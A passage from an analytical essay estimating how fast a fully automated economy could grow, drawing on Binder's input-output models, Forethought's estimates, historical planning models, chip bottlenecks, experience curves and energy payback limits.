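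Let a be the new capital that each unit of working capital yields in a year, after wear, and τ the lag in years. The capital that starts work today came from the output of τ years ago, so the stock K grows according to

dK/dt = a·K(t − τ)

If the stock grows steadily at the rate λ, it was smaller τ years ago by a factor of e^(−λτ). Substituting this gives

λ = a·e^(−λτ)

The unknown rate appears on both sides of the equation because a delay holds back growth more when growth is faster. One can solve the equation by guessing a rate and repeatedly feeding the result back in. With a = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, a first guess of 0.8 gives 0.54, then 0.61, and the results soon settle at 0.59.

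| Construction lag | Growth rate if a = 0.8 | Growth rate if a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 (doubles in 10 months) | 1.60 (5 months) |
| Half a year | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.98 (8 months) |
| One year | 0.49 (17 months) | 0.75 (11 months) |
| Two years | 0.38 (22 months) | 0.54 (15 months) |

Doubling the productivity of machines doubles the growth rate if there is no lag, but raises it by only 44 per cent if the lag is two years. When the lag is much longer than the time that capital takes to produce its own value, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of productivity, and shortening the lag becomes the better way to speed up growth.

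Binder's full calculation uses separate lags for buildings and other capital. With a lag of half a year for buildings and about five weeks for everything else, the growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.66. With lags of two years and six months, it falls to 0.46. Because the two groups carry about equal weight in a fast-growing economy, the one-line equation gives nearly the same rates (0.65 and 0.45) if τ is the average of the two lags.

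Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The effective lag is only about half the building time, because builders order materials as they go and the last materials hardly wait before they are used. Even if builders worked no faster than they do now, every building took two years, and equipment waited three months on average, the growth rate would be 0.57 per year and the doubling time 1.2 years.

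Binder's third post gives each industry its own lag. It assumes that nobody waits for permits and that building takes no longer than the fastest times on record, and it arrives at 0.68. It leaves out queues for scarce equipment, such as the years that buyers wait for a large power transformer that takes about three months to make. Leaving out the queues is right for an economy that already has enough transformer plants, but not for one that is still building them.

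Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.59 a year for round-the-clock use, or a doubling time of 1.2 years. This includes higher mineral and energy costs, and lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Consumption reduces the rate further.

### Two rougher estimates

Davidson and Hadshar, in a note for Forethought, reach a similar figure without input-output tables. Their first method is to compare the value of a factory's capital with the value the factory adds in a year. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion a year could produce its own value in capital goods in one year.

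For American manufacturing in 2022, the note gives $2.6 billion of value and $5.4 billion of physical capital. It must mean trillions. The BEA data behind Binder's calculation put all private equipment and structures in the country at about $27 trillion, and manufacturers own far more than 0.02 per cent of that. The mistake does not affect the ratio of 5.4 to 2.6, or about two years. (The note's summary table prints the ratio upside down, but the text uses it correctly.)

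The existing factories would take two years to produce their own value if the new ones produced nothing. If new capital started producing as soon as it existed, the stock would grow at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 1.4 years, ignoring wear. Davidson and Hadshar instead start from the two years and adjust for other factors. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of new capital, and robots would cost something too, but Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than make up for that. They also expect better management by AI to shorten the time by a factor of two to four, so they settle on a year or less.

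This method is simple, but value added leaves out what manufacturers buy from mines and power stations. The method works only if those suppliers need about as much capital per dollar of value added as factories do, and power stations need much more. Binder's tables include the suppliers' capital. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to this approach, and both calculations rely on BEA data, so the agreement between their results is not independent confirmation.

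Their second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average speed would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months.

Davidson and Hadshar don't think robots could double that quickly. The $100,000 includes only a small yearly charge for the factory, which investors might expect to use for ten years. If robots had to double in one year, each year's output would have to pay for a new factory, making the charge ten times higher. With two years to double, the charge would be five times higher, but the robot would earn 4.8 times its price. This looks affordable because the factory is only part of that price. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them in a year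 or two. These corrections lengthen the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human office work bring it back to about a year.

Binder's figures for the same kind of robot give a payback time of six weeks, mainly because he assumes a cheaper body. Yet his economy takes about a year to double. Robots are a small part of what it has to reproduce, so their payback time is a poor guide to how fast everything else can grow. Davidson and Hadshar also put less weight on this method than on the first.

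The figure of "about a year" is more tentative than it sounds. The end of the appendix puts the first doublings at "a few years, rather than months or decades". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The researcher Vasco Grilo commented, when reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. His comment fairly describes what an input-output model can do.

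The tables are in dollars, but general price levels don't affect the result. If the price of steel doubled, the value of steel output and of everybody's steel purchases would both double, and the growth rate would stay the same. Problems arise when the recorded payments don't match the flow of goods, as in Ireland.

Changes in relative prices matter more, because the model holds production methods fixed. A steel mill in the model uses the same equipment per tonne as in 2017, even though labour has become cheap and waiting has become expensive. Firms free to choose would switch to methods suited to the new prices, so the estimate is probably too low on this point.

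This estimate of the maximum rate could be too high because of how statisticians value old machines. Binder uses their figures for net capital, in which machines lose value as they age. A ten-year-old press might be valued at half the price of a new one but still stamp as many panels. An economy that doubled every year would own very few old presses, so it would have to pay full price for nearly all its capacity. If new capital cost 50% more than these figures imply, the maximum rate would fall by roughly a third, but the doubling time would still be under two years.

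Binder also treats the American economy as closed, assuming that domestic plants could use average American methods to make the parts that firms now import. For goods that the country hardly makes any more, the average may come from a few specialised plants that would be hard to copy.

The model leaves out demand. It assumes that somebody wants all the machines and keeps reinvesting in more, whatever happens to prices and profits. But an owner who expected a glut of robots in three years might stop building well before reaching any physical limit.

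The biggest omission is the time and money that research would take, because the calculation treats the AI and robots needed for full automation as already developed.

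## The transition from today's economy

The maximum self-reproduction rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no country has that mix. The United States produces plenty of restaurant meals and office space but few machine tools. Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, the country would first have to build up the industries needed for self-reproduction. How long this takes depends partly on the third premise of the argument, that owners reinvest enough of the output in more machines.

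### Seeding an autonomous sector

Binder begins with a simple model in his series *The AI industrial explosion*. Investors set up an autonomous sector, a group of factories where robots do all the work and which reinvests everything it produces. The rest of the economy stays the same size and supplies the sector with a fraction f of GDP each year, in the form of machinery, buildings and materials. If K is the sector's capital, Y is GDP and λ is the maximum self-reproduction rate, then

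dK/dt = λK + fY

The first term is the sector's own growth and the second is what it receives from outside. If it starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (fY/λ)(e^(λt) − 1)

Let κ be the ratio of capital to annual output, so that the sector produces K/κ a year. Total output has doubled when the sector produces as much as the whole of the old economy, which happens when K = κY. Solving for the time gives

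T = (1/λ) · ln(1 + λκ/f)

About 13 per cent of American GDP goes into physical capital such as structures, equipment and housing. The rest is mostly consumer goods and services that robot factories could not use, so Binder treats 13 per cent as a rough upper limit for f. At that level, total output doubles in about five years, compared with about twelve if f is only 0.1 per cent.

The difference is so small because the sector grows exponentially. Cutting its outside supplies 130-fold leaves it about seven doublings behind. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, each doubling takes 14 months, so the sector makes up the lost ground in eight years. The table gives T in years for several values of f and λ, with κ set at 3, a round number near the American ratio.

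| Share of GDP supplied (f) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 9.7 |

Growth starts slowly in every case. With f at 13 per cent and λ at 0.6, total output is 6 per cent higher after one year, 17 per cent after two and 36 per cent after three, and reaches double its original level 18 months later. With f at 0.1 per cent, output is only 2 per cent higher after six years.

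The 13 per cent case is too generous. The model keeps the old economy at a constant size, but most investment today replaces worn-out capital, so the old economy would shrink if all investment went to robot factories. This matters less than one might expect, since even 5 per cent gives a doubling in six years. A bigger problem is that, in the model, the sector can buy whatever it needs, whether or not the country makes enough machine tools. Accounting for that limit requires looking at separate industries.

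### Seventy-one industries

Binder's second model divides the American economy into 71 industries, each of which can produce only as much as its installed capital allows. A planner decides how much capacity each industry uses and where new capital goes. The planner may leave plants idle but must keep supplying today's consumption of every kind of good, and net exports stay as they are.

The planner needs a goal, but over a long enough period the choice of goal has little effect on most of the plan. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll motorway. A driver with a long way to go will usually take the motorway, even if the entrance is in the wrong direction, and leave it close to the destination. Similarly, a planner who wants as many shoes or as much electricity as possible in twenty years should first shift the economy to its fastest-growing mix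 of industries, keep it there for most of the period, and turn to the chosen product only near the end.

The slow part is shifting the economy to the mix of industries that explosive growth requires. Machinery would have to rise from about 1 per cent of American output to 17 per cent. Machinery and metals would double within months, because the country makes so little of them that diverting a modest amount of resources is enough. Construction would take somewhat longer. Power generation would be the slowest of the four, because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital.

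Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years that output takes to reach two, four and eight times its present level.

| Scenario | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plant used as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Priced labour, plant used as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Priced labour, emergency use | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

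Under "emergency use", meaning plants run round the clock with normal downtime, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. The maximum growth rate for the 71-industry version of the economy is 0.71 a year, or a doubling every 0.98 years, so by the third doubling the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. At today's hours, the third doubling takes 1.5 years, compared with a limit of 1.3.

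Paying for robots and computing adds only a few months to the time the first doubling takes, while longer hours cut that time by almost half. Longer hours help so much because they raise output before anyone has built anything new.

The number of robots also grows from almost nothing. With emergency use, it passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

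These times are the shortest possible with 2017 production methods, because the planner foresees everything and never builds a plant that turns out to be useless. The real transition could take longer, because investors would make expensive mistakes and might hesitate at first, and the first automated building crews would probably be slow. Other factors could shorten it. Production methods would improve, and industry might already have shifted partly towards capital goods by the time AI could do all the work. A country that makes more of its own steel and machinery than the United States does would also start closer to the mix of industries that grows fastest.

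### How much owners have to reinvest

Keeping consumption at today's level is a severe assumption in an economy growing so fast. In the emergency-use scenario, the reinvested share of output passes 60 per cent by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth. Binder doesn't think any real economy would hold consumption down for that long.

He therefore also ran the model with a cap on the share of output that the planner can reinvest. Each cell below gives the years until energy output reaches two and four times its present level. In all cases, plants are in emergency use and the construction lag is the same for every industry.

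| Largest share reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 2.4 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 6.0 | 5.6 / 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 / 6.6 | 5.3 / 8.5 | 6.7 / over 10 |

Saving more than about 70 per cent brings hardly any benefit, because the industries that make capital goods can't physically expand any faster. Even capping saving at 50 per cent delays the first doubling by only two or three months. Construction lags matter more. A one-year lag more than doubles the time to the first doubling if the planner can reinvest freely.

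Binder wrote in August 2026 that electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two, which is close to the middle of this table. A half-year lag corresponds to factories that take about a year to build. Using one lag for everything probably overstates how fast the power industry can grow, because large power stations can take much longer to build than factories.

Consumption can also grow without stopping the expansion. In one version of the model, it rises at a steady rate after the first year, and energy output takes about 3.2 years to double instead of 2.4. Consumption has to wait a year because several industries now sell consumers everything they have left after covering their own costs and replacing worn equipment. They need time to add capacity before they can supply both more consumption and more investment.

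The reinvested share matters much more in the long run than for the first doubling. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a one-year doubling assumes that owners reinvest everything, as a reply in the comments under Forethought's note points out. If people went on consuming 80 per cent of output, as they do now, growth would be five times slower. Capacity would double every five years, growing by about 15 per cent a year, which is half the usual threshold for explosive growth. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would its consumption. If growth is proportional to the reinvested share, as both estimates imply, owners would have to reinvest between a third and two-fifths of output to reach 30 per cent a year.

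That is well above today's American rate, but the boom would push the rate up. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would start up again, and more people might work in factories. Higher prices would also lead some households to put off buying a car or extending a kitchen, which would free materials for factories.

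It is hard to say how far this would go. Economists usually predict saving with a model in which people weigh consumption today against consumption later. The prediction depends on how impatient people are and how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, and Binder sees no good way to choose either number for an economy changing this fast. An arms race would raise saving, while attractive new consumer goods or widespread fear of a coming catastrophe would lower it.

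### Why old buildings help so little

The United States already has about $50 trillion of fixed assets. Binder tested whether converting some of them would be quicker than building everything new, by letting the planner demolish existing capital and recover part of its value as usable components. This saved a few months at most, even with an unrealistically high rate of recovery. Much of the surplus is housing, which can't be used to make steel, and most of the rest is already producing things people need. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars and washing machines doesn't help much either, because they make up less than 2 per cent of consumption.

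Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought are more optimistic about existing capital. They expect a period in which factories switch to making robots, so the first doublings of the robot population wouldn't have to wait for new buildings. Both views could be right. A car plant could probably switch to making robots fairly quickly, but robots are a small part of what an automated economy has to build, and converting car plants wouldn't provide the power stations it also needs.

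### Machines first, consumption later

Planners in poor countries faced the same choice between more consumption now and faster growth later. Grigory Fel'dman, an economist at the Soviet planning commission, published a model of this choice in 1928, and the Indian statistician Prasanta Mahalanobis independently developed a very similar one in 1953. In the paper translated as *National Income and Its Growth*, Fel'dman said he wanted to find out how much the mass of people could consume, and how quickly that could rise, given the structure of the economy.

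The Fel'dman–Mahalanobis model has two sectors, one making capital goods and the other consumer goods. Machines cannot move between sectors once they are installed. Investment therefore equals the output of capital goods, I, and the planner's only decision is what fraction m of it goes back to the capital-goods sector. In a simplified version, where each unit of capital yields b a year in either sector and nothing wears out,

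dI/dt = mbI

dC/dt = (1 − m)bI

where C is consumption. A high m means that consumption grows slowly at first, because few of the new machines go to the factories that make consumer goods. But it also means that I grows faster, and eventually even a small fraction of a very large I is more than a large fraction of a small one. In the long run, consumption grows at the rate mb.

Suppose that b is 0.5 and that the economy starts with 80 units of consumption and 20 of investment. Consumption then develops as follows.

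| Year | m = 20% | m = 60% | m = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 98 | 91 | 83 |
| 4 | 119 | 111 | 91 |
| 6 | 146 | 147 | 111 |
| 10 | 217 | 334 | 278 |
| 12 | 266 | 555 | 570 |

People are worse off for nearly six years if the planner chooses 60 per cent instead of 20, and for almost twelve years if the planner chooses 90 per cent instead of 60. Binder's planner follows an extreme version of the same strategy, giving consumers nothing extra until the end.

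According to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, Fel'dman saw two ways to speed up growth, using existing capital more efficiently and raising the capital-goods sector's share of the capital stock. He advised Soviet policymakers to concentrate on the first until the country was much more industrialised. Binder's results support this order, since round-the-clock operation shortens the first doubling more than any other change he tried.

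The Soviet Union invested a very large part of its output for decades. From 1928 to 1985, its inputs of labour, capital and other resources grew by 3.2 per cent a year and their productivity by 1.1 per cent. Output grew by about 4.3 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it every 16 years. Growth was fast in the 1950s and slowed from the 1960s on.

Soviet industrial growth slowed partly because the workforce grew more slowly than the stock of machines. Full automation would remove this constraint, so the Soviet record is weak evidence against an industrial explosion. Another explanation is that many factories needed replacing at about the same time. Soviet factories lasted about twenty years on average, and most had been built within a short period, so the country could put off replacing them for two decades but then had to replace a great many. An automated economy would face the same problem,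 but only after its growth had slowed, because hardly any of its capacity would be old while the total was doubling every year or two.

India based its Second Five Year Plan, which began in 1956, on Mahalanobis's model. Within two years, foreign currency was running short as imports rose, and inflation was growing. The government cut back the plan in 1958 and replaced it in 1961. Income per head rose by only about 1 per cent a year in the three decades after independence, though many other policies contributed to this slow growth.

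The shortage of foreign currency is the more useful lesson. Mahalanobis had assumed a closed economy, but a country that makes few machines has to buy its first ones abroad, which takes foreign currency. A country trying to build an autonomous sector without its own chip plants or machine-tool makers would have the same problem. Critics also complained that Mahalanobis paid little attention to where the savings would come from. He assumed that industry would provide them, but in a poor country most early savings come from farming.

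### When AI directs human workers

Production might rise a good deal before robots are ready. Forethought describes a stage in which AI can do office work but not manual work, so people do the manual work under its direction. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them and advise them as they worked. The system could also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and could coordinate large projects by keeping track of everyone on them.

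Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply three rough gains:

- Individual workers become twice as productive. In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the mean produced 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average.
- Firms become three times as productive because AI plans and organises their work better. Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average.
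- The number of manual workers doubles as office workers lose their jobs and change occupation.

The product is 12, rounded down to 10. A commenter objected that the estimate assumed a normal distribution of ability, when a distribution with a long tail of exceptional workers fits the evidence better. The gain from bringing everyone up to the level of the best could then be far larger. One of the note's footnotes cites a study in which workers three standard deviations above the mean were 25 times as productive as the median worker.

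The evidence in *The AI industrial explosion* gives better reasons to think the estimate is too high, because it makes the threefold gain for firms look doubtful. Official American data suggest that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces only about 50 per cent more per unit of input than the average plant. Binder attributes about a third of the spread to things that AI could supply, such as better management. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement errors. Closing that third would raise output by about 12 to 15 per cent.

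The estimate also leaves out the machines that the extra workers would need. If the number of workers doubles and each becomes twice as effective, the economy has four times as much labour. Output rises with the 0.7 power of labour in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, so it would grow 2.6-fold if the stock of machines stayed the same. With a threefold gain for firms, the total is about eightfold, and with Binder's smaller gain it is about threefold. More machines would raise output further, but they take time to build.

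In the seeding model, even a threefold gain would let the economy supply the autonomous sector with three times as much each year. With f at 13 per cent and λ at 0.6, the sector would then match the original economy's output about a year and a half sooner. AI direction would not make growth permanently faster, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

### Would chips hold everything up?

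Advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, as a reader suggested under the first post of Binder's series, but mainly in the first years of the transition. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a chip plant can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, made 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips in 2024.

The chip plants also depend on suppliers. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* puts ASML's output at roughly 65 machines a year, with a wait of 12 to 18 months. The essay counts ASML's capacity among the limits that would remain if AI did all the engineering but robots couldn't yet do the manual work.

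A shortage of chips was already holding back AI companies in 2026. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying on an earnings call that cloud companies had told him they began arranging their power supply five or six years earlier, and that their bottleneck was TSMC's chips.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied to the reader that a larger chip industry could make up for slow deliveries. The lag equation gives an idea of how much larger. If the economy grows at 0.6 a year and the effective lag for chip plants is a year and a half, the industry's capital in use and on order must always total about 2.5 times its capital in use. This is affordable for an industry that accounts for a few per cent of output.

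For the first few years, no chip plant ordered after the boom began would be open. Chip supply could grow only through plants already under construction, better use of existing plants, and chips diverted from phones and laptops. Binder acknowledged that his 71-industry model might miss a chip shortage, because it groups chips into a larger industry. The later posts include commissioning delays for chip plants and a 90-day production cycle for advanced chips, but apply them to an economy already growing at its maximum rate.

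The severity of the shortage would depend mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central estimate is that one eight-chip server could replace 130 people, so replacing the whole American workforce of some 160 million would take about ten million chips. At the top of the plausible range for computing per worker, it would take about a billion. Binder accepted that very inefficient AI could slow growth considerably, but he didn't expect this to last long, because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

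Another reader asked whether the problem affected only the most advanced chips, since plants for older chips don't need ASML's scarcest machines and would be easier to build in large numbers. If older chips were good enough to control a robot arm, the shortage would mainly affect the AI systems that plan and supervise the work. Those systems can run in existing data centres, at least until there are too many robots for those centres to support.

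## How the growth rate could rise, and where physics stops it

An automated economy that doubled every year without changing its production methods would grow explosively, but at a constant rate. For the growth rate to rise, machines would have to become cheaper, lighter or quicker, so that each unit of capital produces new capital faster.

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought expect the growth rate to rise as practice makes robots easier to build. They use experience curves to estimate how soon the effort needed to make a robot would halve, which would double the growth rate.

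### Experience curves

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. Forecasters now apply this rule, called Wright's law or the experience curve, to many products. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it in the form

Y = aX^b

where Y is the average cost of a unit, X the number made so far, a the cost of the first unit and b a negative number. Each doubling of X cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^b, the learning rate. If b is −0.32, the learning rate is 20 per cent and the cost halves after about three doublings.

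Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the rule on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, with records covering 10 to 39 years. They fitted several competing formulas to the early part of each record and used them to forecast the rest. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, by a small margin. Even good forecasts of this kind are imprecise. For home solar electricity in 2030, theirs ranged from 0.4 to 11 cents per kilowatt-hour.

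Forethought found no trustworthy curve for robots, so the note borrows from other industries. The last column converts its figures into learning rates.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 50% to 7% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 50% to 24% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 29% to 7% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 29% to 13% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 29% to 7% |
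| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |

Davidson and Hadshar infer from these figures that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. This is a little optimistic, since three of the ranges extend to ten. The figure for the whole economy counts research spending rather than units made, so it applies only if robot research doubles whenever the robot population does.

A more serious difficulty is that cheaper robots alone would hardly raise the growth rate. In Binder's input-output model, making robots and computing free raises it only from 0.56 a year to 0.61. The rate doubles only if everything the economy has to reproduce, including steel mills and power stations, takes half as much effort to build. Those industries would take longer than robotics to double their accumulated experience, because they start with so much more of it. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots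 existed when Forethought wrote its note, and a single large factory could double that total. If the steel made so far equals thirty years of output at today's rate, an economy that doubled every year would need about four and a half years to double the steel total. Forethought accepts that a type of capital with a poor experience curve could hold back all the others.

### A formula that reaches infinity

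If the growth rate did double regularly, the arithmetic would soon become impossible. Let K be capacity, K₀ its starting level and g₀ the starting growth rate, and let the rate double every n doublings of capacity. Then

dK/dt = g₀K(K/K₀)^(1/n)

which is the "rising growth rate" process from the first section, with r = 1 + 1/n. The solution is

K = K₀/(1 − g₀t/n)^n

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero, and K reaches infinity, when t = n/g₀. With a starting rate of 0.693 a year, the rate that doubles capacity annually, and n = 3, this happens after 4.3 years. (Growth speeds up during the first doubling too, so that doubling takes under eleven months. If it took a full year, the date would be 4.8 years.)

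| Doublings before the rate doubles (n) | Time for the first ten doublings | Doubling time by then | Formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 9 hours | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 3.9 years | 5 weeks | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 5.4 years | 3 months | 7.2 years |
| 10 | 7.2 years | 6 months | 14.4 years |
| Rate never rises | 10 years | 1 year | never |

Even slow learning makes a considerable difference over a thousandfold expansion, but extending the curves much further can give absurd results. Forethought estimates that the Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people had built. By that point, the doubling time would be a few days in its cautious case, a few hours in its middle case, and less than a second in its aggressive case. Less than a second is far too short for any expansion that involves pouring concrete.

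Construction lags are one reason the formula must fail. If capital becomes a thousand times more productive but the lag stays at half a year, the lag equation from the section on maximum growth rates gives a doubling time of about a month. Without the lag, the doubling time would be about nine hours. Better machines would presumably shorten the lag too, though hardly to zero.

### Do experience curves show cause?

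The formula also assumes that making more of a product makes it cheaper, but most of the evidence cannot establish this. Under a rival rule, a general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year regardless of how much is produced. Nagy and colleagues found that this rule forecast costs almost as well as Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports little difference in accuracy, and the two rules usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

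Production of most technologies grows roughly exponentially, so it is hard to tell from past data whether costs fall with experience or with time. If a product's cumulative output grows at 10 per cent a year while its cost falls at 5 per cent, the cost halves every 14 years, which is also every two doublings of output, and both rules fit perfectly. They make different predictions only if the growth of output changes, for example if output suddenly starts doubling every year. The cost would then halve every two years if experience was the cause, but still every 14 years if time was. If time was the cause, the growth rate would rise slowly without ever becoming infinite.

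Causation can also run the other way, since a fall in price leads people to buy more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) avoided both problems in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* by studying American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended on military needs and output fell as well as rose. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time, though the shares varied widely between products.

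If that split held for an automated economy, a cost that seemed to halve every three doublings would halve only every six from experience alone. The formula would then put the date 8.7 years away instead of 4.3, or somewhat less than 8.7 once the time trend is added. But the trend includes improvements from research elsewhere, which abundant AI researchers could speed up. So the wartime result supports some acceleration from greater production, but nobody can yet estimate the rate well.

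### New goods from old ones

Experience curves describe people getting better at making the same product, while the biologist Stuart Kauffman's Theory of the Adjacent Possible (TAP) describes how new products arise. In this theory, inventors mostly modify or combine existing things, as when they put an engine on a glider to make an aeroplane. More kinds of goods therefore give inventors more combinations to try.

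Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write this as

M(t + 1) = (1 − μ)·M(t) + Σ αᵢ·C(M(t), i)

Here M is the number of kinds of goods, and μ is the share of them that disappears at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M, and αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that produce something new. The sum runs from pairs (i = 2) up to all M goods.

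If every combination works and nothing disappears, two goods become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. If only one combination in ten thousand works, the number of goods stays low for thousands of steps and explodes at about step 7,800. The rule is the same throughout, and nothing special happens just before the explosion. In a variant where single goods also evolve at 1 per cent a step, the number grows exponentially for about 200 steps and then shoots up. Cortês and colleagues conclude that observers could not predict the date of the explosion until it was under way.

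The equation is an attractive explanation for sudden growth because it needs no special trigger. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use it to explain the Industrial Revolution. They allow combinations of up to four goods, treat the number of goods as the level of technology in a standard production formula, and reproduce the curve of world output from AD 1 to 2015.

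This is a weak test. The model has nine parameters, and its population figures come from the historical record, so part of the upward bend was already in its inputs. Nobody has counted the kinds of goods in the Roman world, and the model fits about equally well whether it starts with 50 kinds or 88. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, point out that population growth could explain the shape more simply, as could a rate of invention that rose over a century or two for other reasons.

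American patents are better evidence about combinations, since examiners label each one with codes for the technologies it uses. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, found that the number of patents has grown only exponentially since about 1860. They can still fit a version of the equation by relating the number of patents to the number of codes, which rose linearly until 1980. But they use a different version for world population and another for milestones in the history of life. The equation is hard to refute because it can produce a plateau, an exponential or a hyperbola, depending on which terms one keeps.

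It also leaves out the work of inventing. Someone has to try each combination, and no economy could try 10³⁸ of them between one step and the next. Cortês and colleagues mention a version limited by the number of inventors but leave it for later work. A new kind of good also adds no capacity until someone builds the plant to make it.

### Methods suited to fast growth

Binder's third post in *The AI industrial explosion* replaces the production methods of 2017 with ones better suited to cheap labour and high interest rates, without any new technology.

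The safest saving is to leave out what human workers need and robots don't, such as offices, canteens, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. This raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

Equipment could also be lighter and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts thirty years, so the machine's output stops mattering early in its working life. It makes more sense to build a cheaper machine that wears out sooner. Binder thinks a 10 per cent cut in capital per unit of output is probably conservative. He is less sure about the larger cuts he tries, because engineers would have to check each type of equipment separately.

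Cheap labour also makes it worthwhile to use more workers and fewer machines, as American industry once did. The growth rate that US input-output tables imply, if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947, when the tables begin. Over that period, companies replaced workers with equipment, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed to make each tonne of steel. Binder had a computer choose the cheapest method for each product from the tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make products similar enough to compare across those years. The computer chose the oldest methods for much of heavy industry and the 1987 methods for most machinery.

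| Methods of production | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| No space or services for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| 2017 methods with no space for people, better management, lighter equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Older methods for all comparable goods, no space for people, better management and lighter equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

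All these rates account for construction lags and assume that owners reinvest everything. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

The old methods are strong evidence because factories really did run on them. But nobody has run a 1947 steel mill with robots, and the comparison becomes less reliable lower down the table. Binder can compare physical quantities for steel or electricity, but for many other goods he has to compare inflation-adjusted dollars, and a dollar's worth of machinery in 1963 was a different product. The tables also leave out the cost of pollution. A figure of 1.12 therefore seems reasonable for a well-run automated economy with known technology, while 1.8 requires several uncertain savings to work together.

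### The energy payback bound

New technology could raise the growth rate further. In the fourth post, Binder asks how far it could do so for one essential product, energy. Every machine takes energy to build, including the machines that supply energy. The energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

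An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than 1/T, where T is the payback time, even if every joule goes into making more panels and nothing else limits growth. If T is ten days, the economy takes at least 6.9 days to double.

With today's technology this bound is tight. In the input-output tables, electricity from large solar farms has a payback time of 1.6 years once the equipment and suppliers behind it are included, so growth cannot exceed 0.64 a year. If the whole economy switched from fossil fuels to such farms at current costs, its maximum growth rate, ignoring construction lags, would fall from 1.15 a year to 0.48, and its minimum doubling time would rise from seven months to seventeen.

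Most of the weight of today's solar panels helps them survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designs a panel to last only one year. It is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, that machines would unroll and staple to the ground. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. It weighs 100 grams per square metre and takes about 4.1 megajoules per square metre to make. In a sunny place it would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, so it would generate the energy used to make it in 28 hours.

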